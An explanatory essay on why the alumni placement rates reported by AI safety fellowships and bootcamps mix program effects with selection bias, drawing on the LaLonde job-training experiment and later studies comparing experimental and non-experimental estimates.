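# What evaluations of job-training and education programs teach about measuring AI safety training programs

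## Selection bias and what AI safety programs report about their alumni

AI safety training programs are fellowships, bootcamps and courses for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They usually report their success as the share of alumni who later work in the field. That share depends on whom a program admitted as well as what it did for them, so a program that picks able and motivated people will have successful alumni even if it adds nothing. Economists have faced this problem since the 1970s, first in studies of whether government job training raised participants' earnings, and later in studies of selective schools, research fellowships and startup accelerators.

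### The programs and how they choose participants

MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is a research fellowship that matches people entering AI safety with experienced researchers as mentors. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program, MATS described its aim as expanding the talent pipeline for AI safety research.

MATS selected applicants for summer 2026 in three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. A language model then scored the remaining applications against rubrics for research skill, technical execution and soft skills. Those who passed applied to particular mentors or research streams, which ranked the people they wanted. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached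 the last stage, 189 appeared on at least one ranking and 126 received an offer, or 5.7% of applicants. The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waitlist.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a similar fellowship. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes four months of full-time research with a mentor and a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States. LASR Labs, a London research program, is much smaller and takes 12 to 16 people at a time.

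Bootcamps are shorter and focus more on teaching than on research. The European camps that ML4Good (2026) advertised last nine days, are free apart from travel and take about 20 people each, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. A typical ML4Good camp gets 130 to 150 applications, and the organizers interview about 40 people. ARENA, a more technical bootcamp, takes about 30 people. BlueDot Impact offers courses, which can reach more people because they require less from each teacher. In 2021, for example, a Cambridge group ran an online seminar series on AI safety with 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

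Published figures for the size of MATS disagree. One count from 2026 gives 60 fellows per cohort, while MATS itself gives about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors. The 126 offers for summer 2026 settle the matter in favor of the larger number, and the 60 probably describes an earlier year. (The first four programs were smaller still, at about 39 alumni each, judging by the response rate of a survey discussed below.)

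Some programs fill a fixed number of places, while others admit every applicant who meets a set standard. A bootcamp of the second kind with room for 25 people would admit only 15 if only 15 of its 100 applicants were good enough. In either case, the people admitted differ from those rejected because the organizers try to select the strongest applicants.

### The counterfactual outcome

A fellowship's effect on a fellow is the difference between the fellow's career and the career the same person would have had without the program. Evaluators call the second career the counterfactual outcome. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from the careers of other people, and rejected applicants are an obvious comparison group.

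The trouble is that rejected applicants may be poor stand-ins. Selection bias is the part of the gap between participants and a comparison group that would exist even if the program did nothing. It enters the comparison in a simple way:

observed gap = effect on participants + selection bias

The identity takes one line to derive. Let A be the average outcome of the fellows, R the average outcome of the rejected applicants, and C the average outcome that the fellows would have had without the program. The observed gap is A − R. Subtracting C and adding it back gives

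A − R = (A − C) + (C − R)

where the first bracket is the effect on participants and the second is selection bias. Anyone with a list of names and an internet connection can find A and R. C appears in both brackets and in no data set.

In a hypothetical fellowship, 80% of fellows work in safety jobs eighteen months after admissions decisions, compared with 30% of rejected applicants. If 65% of the fellows would have had such jobs without the program, the 50-point gap consists of 15 points of program effect (80 − 65) and 35 points of selection bias (65 − 30). But the observed figures would be the same if only 35% of the fellows would have had such jobs anyway, making the effect 45 points, or if 80% would have, making it zero.

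The difference matters a good deal to whoever is paying. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, evaluated one group of grants to career-advising and fellowship programs by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about per unit of cost. Suppose the invented fellowship had 100 fellows and a budget of $4 million. Dividing by the 80 alumni in safety jobs gives $50,000 per transition. Dividing by the 15 who would not otherwise have been there gives about $267,000. (Even this assumes that the 15 did not take jobs that equally able people would have filled, a problem known as displacement.)

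Selection bias can make a program look less effective than it is. A course that seeks out people without contacts in the field might admit applicants with worse prospects than those it rejects, and the raw gap in outcomes between the two groups would then understate the course's effect. Comparing participants with people who declined an offer can also understate the effect, since some decline because a safety organization has already hired them. For a program that admits the top 6% of its applicants, though, selection bias very likely makes the program look more effective than it is.

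The counterfactual outcome also depends on when it is measured. Some people whom a fellowship rejects will enter the field a year or two later, either by another route or by reapplying. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied to MATS before. If the invented program mostly brings forward careers that would have happened anyway, its 15-point effect at eighteen months might shrink to almost nothing at five years. Bringing careers forward would still be a real effect, and perhaps a valuable one, but a placement rate from a single date cannot show a funder whether the program changed when people entered the field or whether they entered it at all.

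### What the programs publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety training programs had published about their results. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, which included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship, but not ML4Good. The specialist used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

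| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Programs that discussed the counterfactual at all did so by asking participants for their own estimate of it.

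The reported figures vary widely. LASR Labs said that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, a figure it gave only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage was based on. Business Today reports that, according to Anthropic, more than 80% of earlier fellows produced research papers or other public technical work.

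Ranking the programs by these numbers would be a mistake, because the numbers count different things and the programs admit different people. A fellowship that accepts a dozen people who already do research should have a higher placement rate than an introductory course, even if the course changes more careers. The more selective a program is, the higher its placement rate tends to be and the less that rate shows about the program's effect.

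The audit's count of zero covers only public documents, so it does not rule out unpublished evaluations. MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the investigations. They may well explain why funders are confident, but outsiders cannot check whether they had a comparison group.

AI Safety Camp, which organizes part-time research projects, published an outside assessment. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, disclosed that the camp's organizers had commissioned the work and that the directors of the authors' firm, Arb Research, were alumni of the camp. In addition to using a survey, the team looked up the careers of 101 participants from three rounds of the camp, compared their involvement in safety research before and after, and judged whether those who became more involved would have done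 so without the camp.

That last step was necessary because a before-and-after comparison assumes that someone who applied to a safety program would not have become more involved without it. The assessors acknowledged that the camp draws people who are already interested, and that some of those whose involvement jumped might not have needed it. Their estimate is more careful than a raw count, but it still depends on their guess about what each person would have done without the camp, which is the hardest part to estimate.

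ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. By its own account, the assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who did not respond, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good set its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, but not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

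MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that not every hire has to be one that wouldn't have happened without the program. It deliberately admits the strongest applicants it can find, and it was already working on a new impact analysis. This is a reasonable account of the program's purpose, but selecting the strongest applicants would produce a high placement rate with or without a fellowship. Showing that the program speeds people up, like showing that it changes their direction, requires an estimate of what they would have done without it.

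Neither organization appears to have published a comparison group as of early October 2026. MATS has put a long statistical study of its admissions online, and *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists an analysis of which application features predict later publications. That analysis follows only alumni, so it leaves out the applicants MATS rejected.

### What the MATS alumni survey can and cannot show

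MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs, so its data are a useful illustration of the problem. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or limiting the damage if they do not) and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a combined placement rate of 78%.

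The first problem is that 54% of alumni did not answer the survey. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 reported working on alignment. The true rate would be 36% if none of the roughly 85 nonrespondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. It is presumably well inside these limits, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from it, so the 78% rate among respondents is more likely to be too high than too low.

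A perfect response rate would fix A in the identity above but would not change C. Most of these alumni had wanted to do alignment research before MATS admitted them, and experienced researchers had judged them promising. A large share would have entered the field without MATS, but the survey contains no data from which to calculate that share.

When asked about the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without one. The auditor took this as a sign that MATS may be measuring its own selection of participants, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have reached the field anyway.

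That reading is plausible, but the figure does not establish it. Someone might also give up a stipend because they expect the fellowship to greatly improve their prospects, which would suggest a large effect. The 30% does show that many participants were strongly committed, valued the program highly, or both. Such commitment raises a person's chance of a safety career with or without MATS, and the rejected applicants may have had less of it. An evaluator who compared the two groups only on degrees and test scores would miss any such difference.

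The survey did ask about the counterfactual more directly. Of the respondents, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, while 10% said the program had brought publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These are participants' own guesses about what would have happened without the program, and the 78% figure combines "possibly" with "probably".

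A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked what the program had done for them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS warns in its analysis that the survey was opt-in, that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented, and that the results are evidence about the upper bound of the program's impact. Treating them this way assumes that alumni who didn't respond did worse and that selection bias is positive, both of which seem likely.

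One argument is that selection into MATS might matter less than all this suggests. MATS (2026) found that features of an application explain little of the variance in the ratings that mentors later give fellows: 8%, 34% and 26% in three successive cohorts, which the paper summarizes as at most about 25%. If staff can barely tell who will do well, perhaps the fellows are not so different from the applicants who were turned away.

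This is more convincing for applicants near the cutoff than for the whole pool. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and any measure of ability will predict less among people who have all passed a demanding filter than among all 2,203 applicants. A mentor's rating of a summer's research also differs from whether someone has a job eighteen months later, which depends on persistence, money and contacts as well as talent. Weak prediction among fellows is therefore compatible with a large selection bias when fellows are compared with the average rejected applicant. But it does suggest that the 126th and 127th applicants on the list are hard to tell apart.

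### What a randomized trial does to the bias

In a randomized trial, chance decides which eligible people are offered a place. J-PAL (2026), a research network that specializes in such trials, similarly describes offering training to some people at random and using the others as the comparison group.

Suppose the invented fellowship has 50 places and finds 100 applicants above its bar. Before the draw, each applicant already has a counterfactual outcome, the career they would have if they did not attend. Some are determined and well connected and would get a safety job anyway, while others would drift away from the field. A lottery picks the winners at random, so determined applicants are no more likely to win than the others. If 65% of the 100 would get safety jobs without the program, then on average so would 65% of the winners and 65% of the losers.

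In the identity, C and R are now equal on average, so the second bracket is zero. If everyone who wins a place takes it up, and the program raises the winners' rate to 80% while the losers' rate is 65%, the whole 15-point gap is the program's effect. The evaluator doesn't need to know what any particular fellow would have done without the program, because the losers' average estimates what the winners' average would have been.

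A lottery balances the groups, on average, on everything that was true of the applicants beforehand, including traits nobody has measured. An evaluator without a lottery can compare fellows with rejected applicants who have the same degrees, test scores and work history, and this may remove much of the bias. But the evaluator can match only on what is in the applicants' files, which usually don't show whether someone would have done the fellowship unpaid.

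J-PAL notes that even a randomized evaluation relies on the assumption that the groups are truly random. An organizer who quietly moves a favorite applicant from the losing list to the winning one reintroduces selection. Even a truly random draw balances the groups only on average. In any single draw, the winners may happen to include a few more of the determined people, and with 50 people in each group, a few people are several percentage points. This kind of error shrinks as the groups grow, but selection bias does not. If the fellowship chose 10,000 fellows the old way and compared them with 10,000 rejected applicants, it would get a very precise estimate of 50 points, but the effect would still be 15.

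## The National Supported Work experiment as a test of non-experimental methods

An evaluator who has run a randomized trial can use it to test cheaper, non-experimental methods. She replaces the control group with a comparison group from a survey, uses the method she is testing to adjust for differences between that group and the people who received the program, and checks whether the resulting estimate matches the trial's. Evaluators call this a within-study comparison. The best-known example is LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), which tested the methods economists were then using to evaluate job training.

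### The program and its trial

The National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people with very poor employment prospects: mothers who had been on welfare for years, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high school dropouts. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC) ran it at ten U.S. sites in the mid-1970s. Participants were guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months and worked in crews of three to five that met often with a counselor. In Hartford, some worked at a gas station and others at a printing shop. The jobs paid less than regular work, and participants had to find regular jobs when their term ended. The program cost $9,100 per welfare mother and about $6,800 per other participant, in the 1982 dollars LaLonde used throughout.

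MDRC randomly chose which qualified applicants got a job. The experiment covered 6,616 people, about half of them controls, but LaLonde could use far fewer. He needed earnings for a full calendar year both before and after the program, so he dropped men who had entered before January 1976 or were still in the program in January 1978. Many other people had missed their follow-up interviews, and to save money MDRC had scheduled the later interviews for only a random part of the sample. That left 297 men from the program and 425 male controls. The female sample, all welfare mothers, had 600 participants and 585 controls.

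The two groups of men had earned almost the same in 1975, $3,066 and $3,027. In 1978 the program group earned $5,976 and the controls $5,090, so the trial's estimated effect was $886. For women, the estimated effect on 1979 earnings was $851.

These two figures are the benchmarks, and the one for men is not very precise. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move the estimate, is $476, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,800. A non-experimental estimate of $300 would therefore be hard to fault, but most of the misses were much further from the benchmark than that.

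### Survey respondents in place of the control group

LaLonde then took comparison men from two national surveys. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows American households from year to year, supplied about 2,500 male household heads. The Current Population Survey, linked to Social Security earnings records, supplied about 16,000 men. Economists evaluating federal training programs often used groups like these. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, list the men's characteristics:

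| | Program group | Randomized controls | Population Survey men | Panel Study men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 24.6 | 24.5 | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| High school dropouts | 73% | 81% | 30% | 31% |
| Married | 17% | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| Black | 80% | 80% | 7% | 25% |
| No work in 1975 | 37% | 42% | 11% | 10% |
| Average 1975 earnings | $3,070 | $3,030 | $13,650 | $19,060 |

The survey men were about ten years older than the participants and had earned four to six times as much before the program began. LaLonde tried to remove these differences with the standard methods of the time. Here are some of his estimates of the program's effect on men's 1978 earnings:

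| Method | Randomized controls | Population Survey men | Panel Study men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gap in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Gap adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Gap in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Gap in earnings growth, adjusted for age | $856 | $195 | −$749 |
| Gap adjusted for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | $802 | −$1,102 | −$2,119 |
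| Gap adjusted for all recorded characteristics | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

The choice of method hardly changes the estimate when the comparison group is the randomized controls, but it determines whether the program appears to help or harm when the comparison group is men from surveys. An official who had only the bottom row, which uses the most information, would have concluded that Supported Work lowered men's earnings by about $800 to $1,200 a year.

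Narrowing the comparison group did not reliably help. LaLonde picked out 305 Population Survey men who were out of work in 1976 and had been below the poverty line in 1975. Their 1975 earnings averaged $2,729, close to the participants' $3,066, but the estimates still ranged from −$1,637 to $1,466 depending on the method. He also tried James Heckman's two-step method, which models who enters the program and uses that model to correct the earnings comparison. This usually brought the estimates closer to the benchmark, but for men they still ranged from −$1,333 to $213.

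For women, the estimates tended to be too high instead of too low. Adjusting for all recorded characteristics gave estimates of $1,041 with the Population Survey women and $2,097 with the Panel Study women, against a benchmark of $851. An evaluator therefore could not have corrected the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction.

Fraker and Maynard (1987), in *The Adequacy of Comparison Group Designs for Evaluations of Employment-Related Programs*, tested comparison groups from the Current Population Survey against the same experiment. They too found that the estimates depended on how they built the comparison group and which statistical model they used. They added that there was no way to tell in advance whether a comparison-group study would give a valid answer, which is the more serious problem for anyone without a trial. LaLonde could identify which of his estimates were close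 to the experimental benchmark only by comparing them with it.

### The dip in earnings before enrollment

LaLonde argued that a careful economist would not have trusted the estimates from earnings growth, even though they look like the best in the table, because people's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a training program. Orley Ashenfelter had described this pattern in 1978, and economists now call it Ashenfelter's dip.

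The dip exists because people often look for training after a setback such as losing a job. In the full Supported Work sample, men in the program group had earned $2,860 two years before training and $1,472 in the year before. Part of a fall like that is temporary bad luck, so earnings will partly recover even without training.

The randomized controls make the recovery visible. Their average earnings went from $3,027 in 1975 to $2,121 in 1976, then up to $3,403 in 1977 and $5,090 in 1978, all without the program. A before-and-after comparison would credit the program with the participants' whole gain between 1975 and 1978, which was $2,910. But the controls gained $2,063 over the same period, so the before-and-after figure is more than three times the true benchmark of $886. (Some of the controls' gain may also reflect a better economy or the ordinary rise in young men's pay.)

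Subtracting the earnings growth of a survey group doesn't solve this, because most survey respondents were not recovering from a recent setback. Average earnings among the Population Survey women rose by only about $230 between 1975 and 1979. Subtracting that growth gives an estimated effect of $3,578, roughly four times the benchmark. For men, the same method happened to give an estimate closer to the benchmark, but adjusting for age changed both estimates by more than $1,000.

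An evaluator can instead compare participants with survey respondents who earned equally little in the year before the program. This comparison is better, but with only one year of earnings, the evaluator cannot distinguish people who are always poor from people who had one bad year. Several years of earnings history would help, but LaLonde had only one.

### What an adjustment has to assume

Later work spelled out what any such adjustment requires. Let *X* be a man's recorded characteristics, let *W* be 1 if he was in the program and 0 if he came from a survey, and let *Y*(0) be his 1978 earnings if he did not take part, which for participants is the counterfactual outcome.

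Unconfoundedness is the assumption that *W* is independent of *Y*(0) given *X*. It implies that, among men with the same recorded characteristics, participants would have earned the same on average without the program as the survey men did. Overlap is the assumption that Pr(*W* = 1 | *X*) is below 1 for every participant, so that each kind of participant has counterparts in the survey.

If both hold, the calculation is simple in principle. The evaluator finds the average earnings of survey men with each participant's characteristics, averages these figures over all participants, and subtracts the result from what the participants actually earned. The result is

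adjusted gap = effect on participants + leftover bias

where the leftover bias is the average difference in *Y*(0) between participants and survey men who look the same on paper. Unconfoundedness is the claim that the leftover bias is zero. It fails if, say, participants are less persistent than survey men with the same age, schooling and earnings, and persistence affects later pay.

In practice, few men in the survey data match a given participant on every characteristic. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proposed the propensity score, the probability that someone with characteristics *X* is in the program group. They proved that if unconfoundedness holds given all of *X*, it also holds given the score alone, so the evaluator can compare men with similar scores instead of matching them on every trait.

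Suppose the data contain 10 participants and 40 survey men of a certain type. The score for that type is 10/50, or 0.2. Giving each survey man a weight of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, makes the 40 count as 10, to match the 10 participants. Doing this for every type produces a comparison group whose recorded traits resemble those of the participants. If a type has 10 participants and no survey men, its score is 1 and no weighting can produce a comparison. The evaluator then has to drop those participants or extrapolate from other types, as LaLonde's regressions did when the groups were very different.

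### The dispute over matching

Thirteen years after LaLonde, *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (Dehejia and Wahba, 1999) applied propensity scores to his data and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Dehejia and Wahba grouped or matched men with similar scores and discarded survey men who didn't resemble any participant. Their estimates came close to the experimental result and changed little with how they specified the score.

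They had also changed the sample. Because of the dip, they wanted two years of earnings before the program, so they kept only men whose 1974 earnings they could establish. These were men who had joined early, plus later entrants known to have been unemployed before random assignment. This left 185 participants and 260 controls. Comparing these groups was still a fair experiment, since the selection used only facts from before random assignment. But the benchmark rose from $886 to $1,794, apparently because the program helped these men more, who were poorer and more often out of work than the original sample.

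*Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?* (Smith and Todd, 2005) found that matching results were highly sensitive to both the variables in the propensity score and the sample. Smith and Todd argued that the success depended on a particular subsample and set of variables. *Practical propensity score matching* (Dehejia, 2005) replied that each combination of participants and comparison group needs its own specification of the score. A specification that works for one sample may not balance the characteristics in another, so reusing it there is not a fair test of matching.

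Later evidence favors Smith and Todd, though Dehejia's defense of the method is reasonable. The *Online Supplementary Materials for Imbens and Xu (2025)* contain estimates for LaLonde's original men from nine adjustment methods, from ordinary regression to recent machine learning. Imbens and Xu estimated the scores again for each sample with a flexible algorithm, which should deal with much of Dehejia's objection. All nine methods gave negative estimates with both the Population Survey men and the Panel Study men. Cutting the samples down to comparable people did not turn any of them positive.

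The same supplement makes it possible to ask whether the new men or the extra year of earnings made the difference. Take the method that combines a propensity score with a model of earnings, and the Population Survey as the comparison group:

| Men in the sample | Earnings history used | Benchmark | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dehejia and Wahba's subsample | 1974 and 1975 | $1,794 | $1,550 |
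| Dehejia and Wahba's subsample | 1975 only | $1,794 | $1,429 |
| LaLonde's original men | 1975 only | $886 | −$271 |

Removing 1974 earnings barely changes the result, but going back to the original men makes the error about three times as large. With the Panel Study, however, leaving out 1974 earnings moves the estimate for the subsample from $1,512 to −$657. So Dehejia and Wahba were right to want a longer earnings history, but the choice of men mattered more for their best-known success.

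### Agreement among methods and the placebo test

Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed Dehejia and Wahba's subsample. They found very poor overlap, with many participants having no real counterpart in either survey. They then dropped people without counterparts and paired each remaining participant with one man from the survey who had a similar score. This left 164 of the 185 participants when the comparison group came from the Population Survey, but only 80 when it came from the Panel Study.

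Trimming changes which participants the estimate covers. Among the 80 men left in the Panel Study comparison, the trial's own estimate falls from $1,794 to $306, with a standard error of $986. An evaluator who requires overlap gets an estimate only for participants who resemble people in the survey, and these may not be the ones the program helps most. Imbens and Xu also used the randomized controls to decide whom to trim, so that they would have an experimental benchmark for the trimmed sample, and an evaluator without a trial could not follow that exact procedure.

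Imbens and Xu then ran placebo tests, which estimate the program's "effect" on something it cannot have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before these men entered the program, so the true effect is zero. They adjusted for the other characteristics, including 1974 earnings, and trimmed the samples again without using any 1975 data. A large estimate after adjustment means the groups probably still differ in ways that matter. The ranges below cover the nine adjustment methods.

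| Comparison group | Benchmark effect on 1978 earnings | Adjusted estimates | Placebo estimates for 1975 earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population Survey, full | $1,794 | $1,023 to $1,729 | −$1,587 to −$1,097 |
| Population Survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 | −$1,689 to −$1,231 |
| Panel Study, full | $1,794 | $4 to $2,438 | −$4,347 to −$1,914 |
| Panel Study, trimmed | $306 | −$2,038 to −$1,429 | −$4,229 to −$3,456 |

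With the randomized controls, the placebo estimates were between −$210 and $274, and none differed significantly from zero. With the survey men, every method failed the placebo test. Even in the Population Survey comparison, where the effect estimates look good, the methods produced an "effect" of more than $1,000 on past earnings, which the program could not have changed.

A failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the test's adjustment, but the main analysis includes them, and they may capture most of what separates the groups. An evaluator with no trial, however, would have no good reason to believe this. The estimates for individual types of men are another warning sign. In the full Population Survey comparison, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 under the method whose average estimate came within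 about $250 of the benchmark, while the range in the experimental data was −$236 to $3,817. The average was probably accurate partly because errors happened to cancel.

Trimming narrowed the spread of the nine Panel Study estimates from more than $2,400 to about $600. All the trimmed estimates were negative, and the closest was still more than $1,700 below the trial's estimate, even though such close agreement would look reassuring in an ordinary study. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference from the trial. But the pattern is similar with LaLonde's original men and the trimmed Population Survey group, where the estimates lie between −$604 and −$330, against a benchmark of $802.

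The equation for the adjusted gap shows why. All nine methods estimate the same quantity, the gap between participants and survey men with the same recorded characteristics. They differ in how they calculate it, but these differences matter little once the groups overlap. If the participants differ from the survey men in some unrecorded way, the resulting bias is part of the gap, so all nine estimates will include it and a tenth method will not remove it. Agreement among the methods is evidence that an evaluator has calculated the adjusted gap correctly, but not that the gap equals the program's effect.

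Most of the later debate concerned only men, because the original data on women were missing until Sebastian Calónico and Jeffrey Smith reconstructed the female sample in 2017. They found that selection was less severe among women. Using their data and the Panel Study women, Imbens and Xu got estimates between $775 and $1,229, against an experimental benchmark of $821. But most methods again failed the placebo test, this time by finding a gap in the number of children women had in 1975, which the program could not have affected. Without the trial, an evaluator could not have known that the women's estimates were roughly right and the original men's estimates had the wrong sign.

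A comparison group can pass a placebo test and still give a wrong estimate, as one of LaLonde's smaller groups did. It included 118 Panel Study women who were on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $80 of the participants', and seven methods gave estimates of the program's effect between $2,915 and $3,145. Neither the earlier earnings nor the agreement among methods gave LaLonde a reason to reject these estimates, but they were about $2,100 too high. The women were about eight years older than the participants, and similar earnings in a single year were a poor guide to how the two groups' earnings would later grow.

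The placebo test is harder to pass by accident when the data cover more years of earnings before treatment. Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before the players won. The raw comparison failed the placebo test, because winners of smaller prizes had earned about $4,600 a year less before the win than people who won almost nothing. After Imbens and Xu adjusted the comparison with the method that combines a propensity score with a model of earnings, the gap was about $180, well within the range of chance. Most of the adjusted estimates for these winners were similarly close to zero. There was also good reason to expect unconfoundedness in this study, because a lottery decided who won and the adjustment mainly had to account for how many tickets people bought and who answered the survey.

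## Comparisons across many programs: when non-experimental estimates come close

LaLonde tested non-experimental methods on one program, whose participants had little in common with the survey respondents he compared them with. By 2003, researchers had repeated this test on enough other programs to ask how far off non-experimental estimates typically are and what makes them more accurate.

### How a within-study comparison works and what can spoil one

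Let T be the average outcome of people in a program, K the average for the randomized controls, and N the average for a non-experimental comparison group after adjustment. The trial's estimate is T − K and the non-experimental estimate is T − N. The estimated bias is the difference between them:

(T − N) − (T − K) = K − N

The program group's result, T, cancels out, so a researcher can run the test without data on that group by comparing a trial's control group with people from elsewhere. Since neither group was in the program, any gap that remains after adjustment comes from error in the method or chance in sampling.

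Sampling error can be large. LaLonde's benchmark for men had a standard error of $476, so even a non-experimental estimate that equaled the true effect would, on average, differ from such a benchmark by about $380. Checking whether two estimates agree on statistical significance is an even worse test. Two identical trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, agree on significance only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

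K − N can also reflect differences unrelated to who chose the program. Heckman objected that the survey respondents LaLonde used for comparison lived in different labor markets from the participants and answered different questionnaires about their earnings. If only one questionnaire prompts people to remember odd jobs, the two groups will report different earnings even if they earned the same. A similar problem arises if the trial estimates the effect of being offered the program while the non-experimental method estimates the effect on people who attended.

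An analyst who knows the trial's result can also spoil the test, without any dishonesty, by adjusting the model until the estimate lands near that result and then stopping. Having the non-experimental data analyzed by someone who hasn't seen the benchmark guards against this. That is hard to arrange with the Supported Work data, because the benchmark was published in 1986.

### Twelve studies of training and welfare programs

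Glazerman, Levy and Myers (2003), in *Nonexperimental Versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts*, pooled 12 within-study comparisons of programs meant to raise earnings. The studies covered nine programs, and four of them used Supported Work. They yielded 1,150 estimates of bias, each a non-experimental estimate minus the corresponding experimental one. (The figures here come from the May 2003 draft and are in 1996 dollars of annual earnings.)

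The non-experimental estimates missed by an average of $1,477, ignoring direction. This average falls to $1,110 with more weight on large trials and less on studies that reported many estimates for the same sample. It rises to $2,325 when each of the 69 combinations of study and method counts once. The choice of weights matters because one study supplied 564 of the 1,150 estimates.

Even the lowest of these figures is large for these programs. Control group members in many of the trials earned about $10,000 a year. Job Corps, a federal program that cost about $16,500 per trainee, had passed a cost-benefit test based on an effect of about $1,200 a year, and an error of $800 would have reversed that result.

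The average miss varied with how the researchers built the estimate:

| Feature of the estimate | Average miss (weighted) |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison group from the same labor market | $885 |
| Comparison group from a national data set | $2,131 |
| Used earnings from before the program | $1,003 |
| Did not use earlier earnings | $1,591 |
| Regression | $958 |
| Matching | $924 |
| Selection models or instrumental variables | $1,412 |
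| No adjustment | $1,515 |
| Passed a placebo or similar test | $1,103 |
| Failed such a test | $2,870 |
| No test reported | $988 |
| Trial with more than 1,500 controls | $800 |
| Trial with fewer than 500 controls | $2,728 |

Regression and matching did about equally well, so the choice between them, though long disputed, mattered less than where the comparison group came from. Selection models, which include the two-step method LaLonde tried, did little better than no adjustment. Placebo tests caught many of the worst estimates, but the estimates that passed had slightly larger errors than those that were never tested. The large errors in small trials may be mostly noise in the experimental benchmark.

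These features tend to occur together, since national surveys often lack detailed background data. Glazerman and colleagues therefore ran regressions on the 69 combinations. Adjusting for background characteristics and using earlier earnings each clearly reduced the miss. A local comparison group reduced it by about $600, but the standard error was about twice that. It is sensible to expect local groups to help, and this fits the other evidence in this section, but these 12 studies are too few to establish it.

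Averaging many estimates doesn't solve the problem either. The errors nearly canceled across all 12 studies, with a weighted average of −$217. But a funder usually wants to know about one program, and the errors for a single program were often in the same direction. All 13 estimates for a Norwegian program were too low, by an average of $4,826. Glazerman and colleagues concluded that evidence of this kind could improve non-experimental designs but "cannot on its own justify the use of such designs."

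One of the 12 studies is especially relevant to fellowships because its comparison groups came from the program's own applicants. Stephen Bell and colleagues (1995) used applicants who had withdrawn, applicants whom staff had screened out, and applicants who had won a place but never showed up. The estimates were off by an average of $813 in either direction, which was among the smaller errors in the 12 studies, and they were $661 too high on average. The screened-out applicants gave much less reliable estimates than the no-shows while the program was running, but similar ones afterward. Adding intake workers' subjective ratings of applicants brought the estimates based on withdrawn and screened-out applicants closer to the trial's.

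### Local comparison groups and longer follow-up

The study with 564 estimates came from MDRC, which had also run the Supported Work trial. In *Can Nonexperimental Comparison Group Methods Match the Findings from a Random Assignment Evaluation?*, Bloom, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2002) used only the control groups from a large trial of mandatory welfare-to-work programs in six states, treating one site's controls as the comparison group for another's. They had up to three years of quarterly earnings from before random assignment, far more than LaLonde had.

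Comparison groups from the same state gave somewhat better estimates than groups from other states, especially over longer periods. With same-state groups, a simple difference in averages or an ordinary regression did as well as more complex methods. Complex methods also helped little with out-of-state groups, though using propensity scores to discard groups whose background characteristics didn't match helped somewhat.

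Errors were noticeably larger in the third to fifth years after random assignment than in the first two. One plausible reason is that local economies change in different ways, so two groups with the same past earnings gradually stop having the same prospects. At a single site, the error could be large in either direction, and researchers could not tell from the data which direction it was. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the best non-experimental methods probably do not work well enough to replace random assignment.

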